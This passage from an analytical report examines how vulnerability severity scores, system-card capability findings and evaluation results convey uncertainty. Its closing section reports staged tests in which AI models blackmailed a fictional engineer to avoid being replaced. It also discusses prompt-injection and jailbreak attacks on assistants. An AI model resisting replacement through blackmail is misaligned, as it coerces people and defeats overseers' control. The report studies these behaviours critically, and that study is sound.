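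Organisations also disagree with one another about severity. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared the severity rankings of ten years of flaws in the Firefox browser, using the developers' bug reports, the security advisories of its maker Mozilla, and the NVD. The three rankings were only weakly correlated. Of ten flaws that Mozilla fixed in one release, only two had the same rank in all three sources. Mozilla put two others in its top group and the NVD put them in its bottom group, although security experts made both assessments.

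The ratings differ partly because they measure different things. The severity rating in a bug report measures how badly a fault disrupts the browser's users, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. But a customer who sorts a repair list by severity will still get a different order depending on where the ratings came from.

### Why customers read severity as risk

FIRST tells users that CVSS measures severity, not risk. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 83% of participants used it to determine severity, as intended, but 56% also used it in risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to fix first. Only 55% used any of the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adjust the base score with at least one of them. Most knew that relying on the base score alone could misdirect their effort. The main obstacle was their employers' practices. One participant said that clients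 asked for CVSS scores even where they were unsuitable, because the system is well known.

Some rules give managers more reason to treat a severity score as an instruction, whatever FIRST says it means. Under the payment card industry's standards, a company generally fails its external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a base score of 4.0 or more. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws on systems connected to the internet and 30 days to repair high-severity ones. In 2021 the agency added a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with separate deadlines, partly because severity alone was a poor guide to what needed fixing first.

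Severity scores are easy to misread as the likelihood of an attack because half of the formula is called "exploitability". That half measures how easy an attack would be, but attackers may ignore an easy attack if the flawed program is rare or they already have a better way in.

Many flaws can be rated severe while few are exploited, as recent counts show. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. Garrity examined 300 flaws found by Anthropic or by members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws. Of the 300, 39 were rated critical and 141 high, but attackers had exploited only two by September 2026. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* cites a larger VulnCheck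 count, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. These shares could still rise, since many of the flaws are new and some attacks go unnoticed.

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit each flaw on the CVE list in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates these estimates daily, using data on past attacks and facts about each flaw, such as whether attack code is public. A team might reasonably repair a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5 and a 40% chance of exploitation before one with a score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance.

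EPSS forecasts cover only a month, so outsiders can soon check the forecasts' calibration against recorded attacks, which they can't do for most AI findings. But each forecast gives the probability that anyone will be attacked. It doesn't measure how likely a particular customer is to be the target, or how bad the attack would be for them.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

CVSS assumes that a flaw is either present in a piece of software or absent, and that an attack will work if the right conditions are met. The attack on the invented assistant worked in 12 of 40 trials, and none of the eight metrics can record that rate.

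Attack complexity is the metric closest to a success rate. Under version 3.1's guidance, complexity is low if an attacker can expect "repeatable success". The attack on the assistant will probably fail on a single attempt but almost certainly work within ten, so a rater could justify scoring its complexity as either low or high. Version 4.0 adds a yes-or-no metric for special conditions, including cases where an attacker may have to launch an attack several times, but it still puts success rates of 1% and 90% in the same category.

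A customer could therefore miss the most useful information in a test. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 nearly 400-fold. In CVSS 3.1, a rater could record such an improvement only by raising attack complexity from low to high. The invented assistant's score would then fall from 6.5 to 5.3, which is still medium.

The other answers are just as open to dispute. The table below changes one at a time.

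| Rating of the hijacked assistant | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As first rated | 6.5 | medium |
| High attack complexity | 5.3 | medium |
| Low loss of confidentiality | 4.3 | medium |
| Scope changed | 7.4 | high |
| No user interaction required | 7.5 | high |

A rater who chooses high complexity and a low loss of confidentiality gets a score of 3.1, which is low, while one who chooses a changed scope and no user interaction gets 8.6, near the top of the high band. Experienced users already disagree on these kinds of choices. For example, only 58% of surveyed users gave the official answer for opening a page with planted code, which is much like asking an assistant to summarise a page.

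The consequences of an AI flaw depend heavily on what the system can reach. Tricking a model into obeying a stranger may do little harm in a chatbot that only writes poems, but it could be very serious in an agent with access to a company's email. Environmental metrics can express this difference if someone fills them in, but a developer publishing a score for its model can't anticipate everything customers will connect it to.

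Jailbreaks fit CVSS even less well. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The attacker is often the user, and the victims may have no connection to the computer system. If no data leaks or changes and the service keeps running, all three impact metrics are "none" and the base score is 0.0. A rater might instead count the failure of the model's refusal training as a low loss of integrity, which gives a score of 4.3 if the attacker needs an ordinary account. Either score would be the same whether the model explained how to pick a lock or how to spread a disease. Critics had earlier complained that CVSS ignored danger to human life when used to score vulnerabilities in medical devices. Version 4.0 added an optional safety metric, but it does not change the base score.

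EPSS is of limited use for AI flaws because it covers only flaws on the CVE list, and many jailbreaks and prompt injections never get an entry there. There is also much less data on past attacks on AI agents to train it on.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guides, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its 2025 draft keeps the CVSS base score and adds a second score out of 10 for the AI agent. Raters give 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten traits, such as how independently the agent acts, what tools it can use, how much it remembers and how unpredictable it is. The final score is the average of the two scores, multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that reflects how far attackers have developed an exploit.

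If the invented assistant scored 6 for its traits, its average would be 6.25. This score reflects the agent's powers, which CVSS neglects. But the traits describe the agent and not the attack, so an attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets the same addition as one that succeeds 30% of the time. Unpredictability raises the score even when it makes a particular attack less reliable. Averaging can also lower a flaw's rating from critical to medium. For example, a flaw scored 9.8 in a simple chatbot whose traits add up to 2 becomes 5.9 at most.

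Raters can also disagree about each of the ten extra traits, and the draft includes no measure of confidence in the finding itself. For a flaw that works only some of the time, a customer learns more from the observed rate and the number of attempts than from any of these totals.

### Counting AI-found flaws by severity

CVSS suits ordinary software flaws better, which AI models now find in very large numbers. Companies often announce the results as counts of "critical" and "high" flaws. Each count depends on at least two judgements, one about whether a flaw is real and one about how severe it is.

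Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic later said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high.

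Anthropic calls all 33,000 flaws "verified", but The Hacker News doesn't report who verified them. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, so the partners most likely checked and rated many of the flaws themselves. They are good judges of their own software because they know it well, but outsiders cannot examine their work. Todd adds that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. It is therefore unknown what share of the 33,000 has been independently confirmed.

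Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because many partners did not take part in the survey. That would be a good estimate if the missing partners had found about as much as those who replied, but partners with impressive results may have been more eager to reply.

Outsiders can follow the open-source scan much more closely. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains, flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records. For open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard, which gave these figures on 2 November:

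| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 | 4.9% |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 | 8.5% |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 | 1.7% |

The dashboard's headline accuracy of 94.2% is the share of *reviewed* candidates that turned out to be real. It shouldn't be applied to the other 31,590, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software security company, made the same objection to an earlier figure.

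VulnCheck questioned the 94.2% rate because Anthropic's public ledger of findings also contained about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The duplicates do not show that the rate is wrong, since Anthropic counts a bug as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. This is a sensible measure of whether a model can recognise a bug, but it overstates how many new problems the model has found. VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes, compared with 629 on the dashboard, because it used the entries marked as fixed in the ledger.

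Unreviewed reports can be much less reliable. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic sent to Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg looked into 34 of them. He confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Only six of the 25 reports he had settled were therefore real vulnerabilities. One heavily examined project can't establish a general error rate, but the result shows why the 94.2% should not be applied to reports that nobody has checked.

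Even a real flaw may have the wrong severity rating. As of May, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had reviewed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos had rated high or critical. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Reviewers had therefore lowered the ratings of nearly a third of the real flaws. Accepting all of the model's findings and ratings would have overstated the number of high or critical flaws by 60%.

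The label "critical" was the least reliable. Help Net Security reports that Echo compared severity ratings for 27 flaws that had entries on the CVE list by May. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the flaws, had rated eight as critical. Independent raters and maintainers later scored only one of those eight as critical. The number rated critical or high fell less steeply, from 23 to 17. In one case, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks in the program Temporal Server. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential, which was not clear from the source code alone.

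Severity ratings are easier to trust when the software's owner sets them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate flaws in its own browser. Its ratings do not always match the NVD's, but readers at least know who made the judgement.

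Anthropic's dashboard lets users filter flaws by the severity rating from Claude, the outside firm or the maintainer, and shows how many flaws each has not yet assessed. This breakdown is more informative than any single total, but news reports are more likely to repeat the total.

Despite the doubts about individual counts, there is evidence that discoveries have increased. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may come from people searching harder with other tools, and the severity ratings are no more consistent than usual. But flaws that organisations have published on the CVE list are better evidence than a model's unchecked candidates.

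## Capability findings in model cards and system cards

Dangerous capabilities have no equivalent of the CVSS score. The company that builds a model usually tests it, decides whether it needs extra safeguards and announces the decision in a system card at launch. The company may write that the model "reaches" a certain level of capability, that it is "treating" the model as if it did, or that it "cannot rule out" that the model does. Only "reaches" expresses a belief about the model's capability, since "treating" describes a decision and "cannot rule out" fits almost any probability above zero.

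### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of *model cards*, which Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a page or two stating who built it, what it was for, how well it worked for different groups of people and which uses to avoid. They also asked developers to explain how they estimated the uncertainty in their figures. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, used 95% confidence intervals.

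System cards are now far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in more than 200 pages. The company offers this model to everyone as Fable and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Mythos. The card expresses confidence in scattered phrases rather than on a scale. For example, the experts who tested the model's biology knowledge mostly used an earlier version without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly. The company says that this "modestly" reduces its confidence in its assessment, but a reader cannot tell how confident it was to begin with.

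Few officials will read past the summary. Wei, in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk drawing on his work at the think tank RAND, guesses that a policymaker may have a minute for a one-page summary. Its wording therefore matters a great deal, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries are worded more confidently than the sections they summarize. Anthropic's summary says Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The detailed chapter says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes this threshold, and the test results support only the claim that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. The chapter on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by saying that Astra reaches the High level in biology. Several paragraphs later, the company says only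 that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High".

A summary can also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a model card summary that gave the model's alignment risk as "low" when the rating in the body of the card was "very low".

There is little research on how non-experts read these documents. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard, Vig and colleagues interviewed 30 people, some AI specialists and some analysts who used models at work without formal AI training. The researchers concluded that the analysts needed guidance and a chance to try the model themselves. But the analysts worked with data for a living, and the study predates today's system cards, so it is weak evidence of how a minister or a journalist would understand "treated as High".

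### Shown present, shown absent, not shown absent

A *threshold determination* is a developer's decision on whether a model has reached a capability level that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and a Critical model can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process itself without human help. Anthropic's CB-1 level also concerns known weapons, and its CB-2 level is for models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

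After testing, a capability can be in one of three states:

- *Shown present*: the model did the dangerous thing, or something close enough to it.
- *Shown absent*: the model failed at something it would have to be able to do, and the testers have good reason to think that better prompting or tools would not have helped.
- *Not shown absent*: the evidence does not settle the question.

When findings leave a question unsettled, writers can make them sound reassuring or alarming. Anthropic says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A company with the same results could instead say it cannot rule one out.

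OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability changed within a month. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

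That was a sensible response, but the announcement was equally consistent with a probability of 3% and one of 90%. OpenAI had test results and expert assessments, so it could probably have given at least a rough range.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra was Critical. In the meantime, OpenAI had tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, and Astra had found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI's experts had also set it to attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. According to the system card, Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

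Even "shown present" involves some judgement here, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes full attacks on two by its experts' set-up. The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This does not refute OpenAI's result, because Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. But readers who see only the word "Critical" will not learn that the testers' results differed.

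In its summary, Anthropic instead compares its models' cyber capability with that of its earlier models. It calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest models for cyber tasks so far and says it has chosen a wider safety margin, so its filters will block some harmless requests. The comparison does not help a customer determine whether Mythos 5.1 would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition.

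Showing that a capability is absent is the hardest of the three. OpenAI says its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score below a threshold cannot by itself show that the model's capability is below it. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional Critical thresholds on all four of the company's current advanced biology tests, and OpenAI again drew a conclusion about how to treat the model, saying that it "does not need to be treated as Critical".

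A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the test covers a skill that the dangerous task requires. Anthropic describes two of its biology tests as measuring abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. Failing them would have been good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. It beat the main benchmarks on both, so Anthropic had to rely mostly on experts' opinions of the model's work. They found that it accepted poor plans, made mistakes that only a specialist would catch and rarely produced new ideas. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, and no expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0.

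Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the next version in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its conclusion. Without that, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The threshold can also change. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "not crossed" may mean different things in successive documents.

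### A rule for action

The "treated as" wording goes back at least to 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice. It did the same with GPT-5 and called this "a precautionary approach", according to a copy of the announcement kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Such *precautionary ratings* are set higher than the evidence alone supports because the evidence is in doubt.

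A simple calculation shows how little such a rating reveals. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the model really is dangerous. If the probability that it is dangerous is $p$, the safeguards are worth adopting when

$$50p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 2\%$$

Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units if a model has High capability. A company should then adopt them if it thinks the probability of High capability is above 2%. A company that puts the probability at 3% and a company that puts it at 95% should both adopt the safeguards, and both can truthfully say that they are treating the model as High. The cutoff falls to 0.1% if the possible loss is 1,000 units, and rises to 4% if the safeguards would prevent only half of the original loss. Readers who see the label can conclude at most that the probability is above the cutoff,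 and they don't know the cutoff.

Readers also cannot reliably infer a company's belief about a model from the safeguards it applies. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still gave it the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. The card does state the belief and the action separately, which is clearer than combining them in "treated as".

Over time, a precautionary rating can also start to look like a confirmed finding. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 the CB-1 rating partly because it is generally more capable than earlier models, which already had that rating as a precaution. This is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but it is not new evidence that any of the models crossed the threshold. Yet the summary describes the model as having the capability, without qualification.

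A company might worry that publishing a probability of 5% would lead people to demand that it drop safeguards that annoy customers. It could respond by also publishing the calculation, since 5% is well above a cutoff of 2%.

### Why many scores have no error bars

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a blog post, quotes Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, on the missing error bars in AI evaluations. He blamed "bad historical convention and laziness" and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience, but said that the company measures error bars internally. He also said that the sample size can be ambiguous, since a science test might have 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 answers to each question, all from a model that the company trained only once.

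For a score of 80%, counting all 1,500 answers gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, while counting the 150 questions gives about 6. Neither margin covers the possibility that a second training run would have produced a better or worse model, and few companies would train a leading model twice to measure that variation.

Error bars can also make rankings uncertain. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. The interval for 83 runs from 74% to 89%, so the second model may be no better. Comparing intervals is only a rough check here, because both models answered the same questions. But even if the second model got right every question the first did, plus four more, all four differences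 would favor the same model by chance one time in eight if the models were equally good.

Current system cards report confidence intervals inconsistently. OpenAI gives them for some of Astra's jailbreak tests but gives none in the text for the four tests behind the High rating in biology. The table below adds rough intervals for those four tests, calculated by applying Wilson's formula to OpenAI's adjusted scores and counting each question as one trial. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

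| Test | Questions | Score | Adjusted score | OpenAI's threshold | Rough 95% interval for adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% | 58–68% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% | 36–55% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% | 80–95% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 56–71% |

OpenAI says Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests. When intervals are included, Astra is clearly above it on two, and the other two results are too close to the threshold to be sure. Averaging several runs could narrow the intervals a little, but accounting for groups of related questions, as in the last test, would widen them.

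These figures have larger sources of uncertainty than sampling error. On the test of hands-on knowledge, how refusals are treated changes the score by 27 percentage points and determines whether Astra passes. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set the threshold for unpublished protocols at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends heavily on how two or three people did.

Small changes in how a company runs a test can also change how models rank. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and it is probably right, but a customer comparing the two models' scores would have preferred Opus 5 before the update and Mythos 5 after it.

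A confidence interval also doesn't account for a model having seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The Wilson interval for 41 out of 41 is narrow, from 91% to 100%, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model's training data included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

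### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the few well-known measures of AI capability that normally come with a confidence interval. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

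In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. It was so wide because the test had few tasks of that length, so the estimate depended on a handful of successes and failures. METR warned that the figure was extremely noisy because the tasks were nearly too easy for the model.

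A time horizon measures the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a person. Many people misread it as the length of time the system can work on its own, a mistake METR corrected in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. The model may finish much faster than a person would. A 50% success rate also means that it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Because the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, a 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 14 hours.

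The trend across models can still be meaningful when each model's interval is wide, because all the models face similar tasks. If those tasks suit AI, every model's measured horizon is too long, and the errors partly cancel when METR compares one model with the next. The error would remain if a reader used a horizon to judge how a model does on messier work, and the interval does not account for it.

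OpenAI uses a similar measure in Astra's system card, for mathematics problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Its chart has an interval for Astra but not for the earlier models, so readers can't properly judge how large the improvement is.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer tells them apart. Saturation makes a conclusion less certain even if the score stays the same or rises. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a test that 90% of dangerous models would pass but only 10% of harmless ones would. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 3%. A few years later, harmless models have improved so much that 90% of them pass too. If the company again starts at 20% and its new model passes, the estimate stays at 20%, because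 dangerous and harmless models are now equally likely to pass.

Anthropic's most concrete tests of whether models can automate AI research no longer register improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes its August risk report as saying that Anthropic is therefore "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic did not run the older tests on Mythos 5.1. In September it relied instead on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research, many of which it has not published. The staff's experience may well be better evidence than a saturated test, but outsiders can't check it.

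Developers treat saturated tests differently. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on a test of running fake social media campaigns. Because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets, Anthropic called the result "inconclusive". OpenAI suspects that two of the three biology tests on which Astra passed the High threshold are saturated, but it rated the model High as a precaution. Both responses are defensible. But a reader who compares only the labels will think that one company found a danger and the other didn't, although neither could fully interpret its results.

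### Four ways to improve reporting

Researchers and governments have proposed several remedies, which address different problems. OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, on which Astra scored 63% or 90%, is a good example to apply them to.

A reader can start by asking whether the test supports the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, tell policymakers to find out what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. To judge the match, they suggest five questions:

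- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Does it agree with an established standard?
- Does it measure the intended ability and not something else?
- Do the results carry over to other settings?
- What happens when people act on the results?

Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions that experts get right 65% of the time. They accept that a high score shows a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but reject it as evidence of general reasoning ability. By the same standard, 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work do not show that a model can guide a novice through an experiment. OpenAI partly concedes this by saying that studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

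The Canadian guide, from ISED, asks the evaluators who write the reports to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. It asks for confidence intervals in almost every report. It also asks how far humans have checked automated scoring, because a program that miscounts refusals would skew every result in the same direction. OpenAI's card does well on much of this list. It explains the refusals, gives both scores and says that the test may be saturated, although the text leaves out the interval.

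STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers a narrower field in more detail. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM asks developers to describe the human baseline, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what results would have changed their conclusion, the last of which would address Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2.

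Evaluation Cards, a public website, instead rates the evidence behind scores that others have published. According to EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the site shows whether someone else could reproduce a score, which risks the developer tested for, who ran the tests, and whether two models' scores are comparable. Only about 3% of the scores it has collected have complete documentation of the set-up. For one leading model, 69% of the results came from outsiders and 31% from the developer, but in some categories every result came from the developer. The guide suggests that officials say what share of a model's results outsiders produced and avoid calling any model "the safest".

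These remedies can conflict. OpenAI has never published the questions on hands-on knowledge, which stops models from learning the answers and keeps dangerous details from attackers. The Canadian guide recommends this kind of secrecy, but it makes the test hard to call reproducible, because nobody else can run it. Independent testing is one way to address this problem. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own virology test on an early version of Astra and reported a score of 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. OpenAI reported 55.8% and 63.1% on its version of the test, so SecureBio's result broadly supports OpenAI's.

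A badge showing that 36% of a model's results are fully documented could also mislead, because a hurried reader may mistake it for a safety score, as customers mistake a CVSS score for a measure of risk. Full documentation also doesn't show that a test is good, since a company can fully document a poor one. The Stanford questions are better for finding poor tests, but readers need time and knowledge to answer them.

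The Stanford brief, the Canadian guide and Evaluation Cards all concentrate on test scores. None of them calls for a developer to state how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, so a company could follow all three and write only that it is treating the model as High.

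## Misbehaviour in staged tests and the rate in real use

To find out whether a model can write a working attack, testers can simply ask it to. Misaligned tendencies are harder to test because they concern what a model does when nobody asks for harm. Researchers usually have to build a situation in which the model might misbehave, and the result then depends on how they built it. Headlines about such tests often run together three claims:

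- *Possible*: a model can behave this way. One genuine instance is enough to show it.
- *Rate in the test*: the model behaves this way in a given share of runs of one constructed scenario.
- *Rate in use*: the model behaves this way in a given share of ordinary sessions.

The rate in use depends partly on how often each kind of situation comes up. If situation $s$ makes up a share $f_s$ of ordinary sessions, and the model misbehaves in a share $r_s$ of those, then

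$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_s f_s r_s$$

A staged test estimates $r_s$, the rate of misbehaviour in one situation, but not $f_s$, the share of real sessions in which that situation arises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 96% of test runs. The situation would produce about 96 cases per million real sessions if it arises in one session in 10,000, but only about one case per billion if it arises in one in a billion. The test also doesn't measure behaviour in other situations, so a model that never misbehaves in it could still misbehave more often in ordinary use than one that does so in 96% of runs.

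### The blackmail tests

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and showed it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but the testers had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

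A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive would replace it that day with a model that shared the new aims. The emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had failed to talk him out of the replacement and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable.

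The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96 times. Ten other models each did so between 51 and 95 times, while GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3 each did so between 9 and 15 times. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

Sampling error matters little here, since the Wilson interval for 96 out of 100 runs from 90% to 98%. Changes to the scenario moved the figure for Claude Opus 4 much further:

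| Version of the scenario | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 96% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Conflicting goal and threat, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| No conflicting goal and no threat | 0% |

The last row is a control condition, in which the models faced neither the threat nor the conflict and did not use the affair for blackmail. This shows that the threat or the conflict triggered the blackmail. But zero cases in 100 runs are still compatible with any rate up to 3.7%. If the true rate were one in 10,000, about 99% of 100-run tests would find no cases, yet a million such sessions would produce about a hundred.

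Anthropic disclosed most of these limits. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so 96% is closer to the highest rate they could find than to an average. They also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a fact mainly because it appears in the story. They knew of no such misbehaviour in real deployments and called the probability of consequences like those in the tests "currently still very low".

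### How news outlets reported the tests

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* gives the trigger but leaves out the test, and the present tense makes it sound like a general rule. The article's first sentence is more careful, with "testing" and "sometimes". Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) also leaves the test out of its headline, although neither the engineer nor the affair existed. The summary underneath adds "in a fictional test". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is the most defensible headline, because "ability" means only that the behaviour is possible.

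PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline without describing the scenario. Few readers know that a rollout is one run of a test, so most can't tell what the 84% is a percentage of, like the pedestrians who wondered the same about a 30% chance of rain. VentureBeat wrote that leading models in the June study showed blackmail rates between 65% and 96%. That range leaves out five of the 16 models, whose rates ran from 0% to 51%. Fortune (2025) did tell its readers that the researchers had set up the tests to force the models' choice.

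Most of these outlets included the caveat in the text, where people who read only the headline would miss it. Journalists were only partly responsible for the drama. VentureBeat wrote that the models "deliberately chose" harmful actions, but Anthropic had itself written of "deliberate strategic reasoning" and of models "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions".

### Lessons from ape language research

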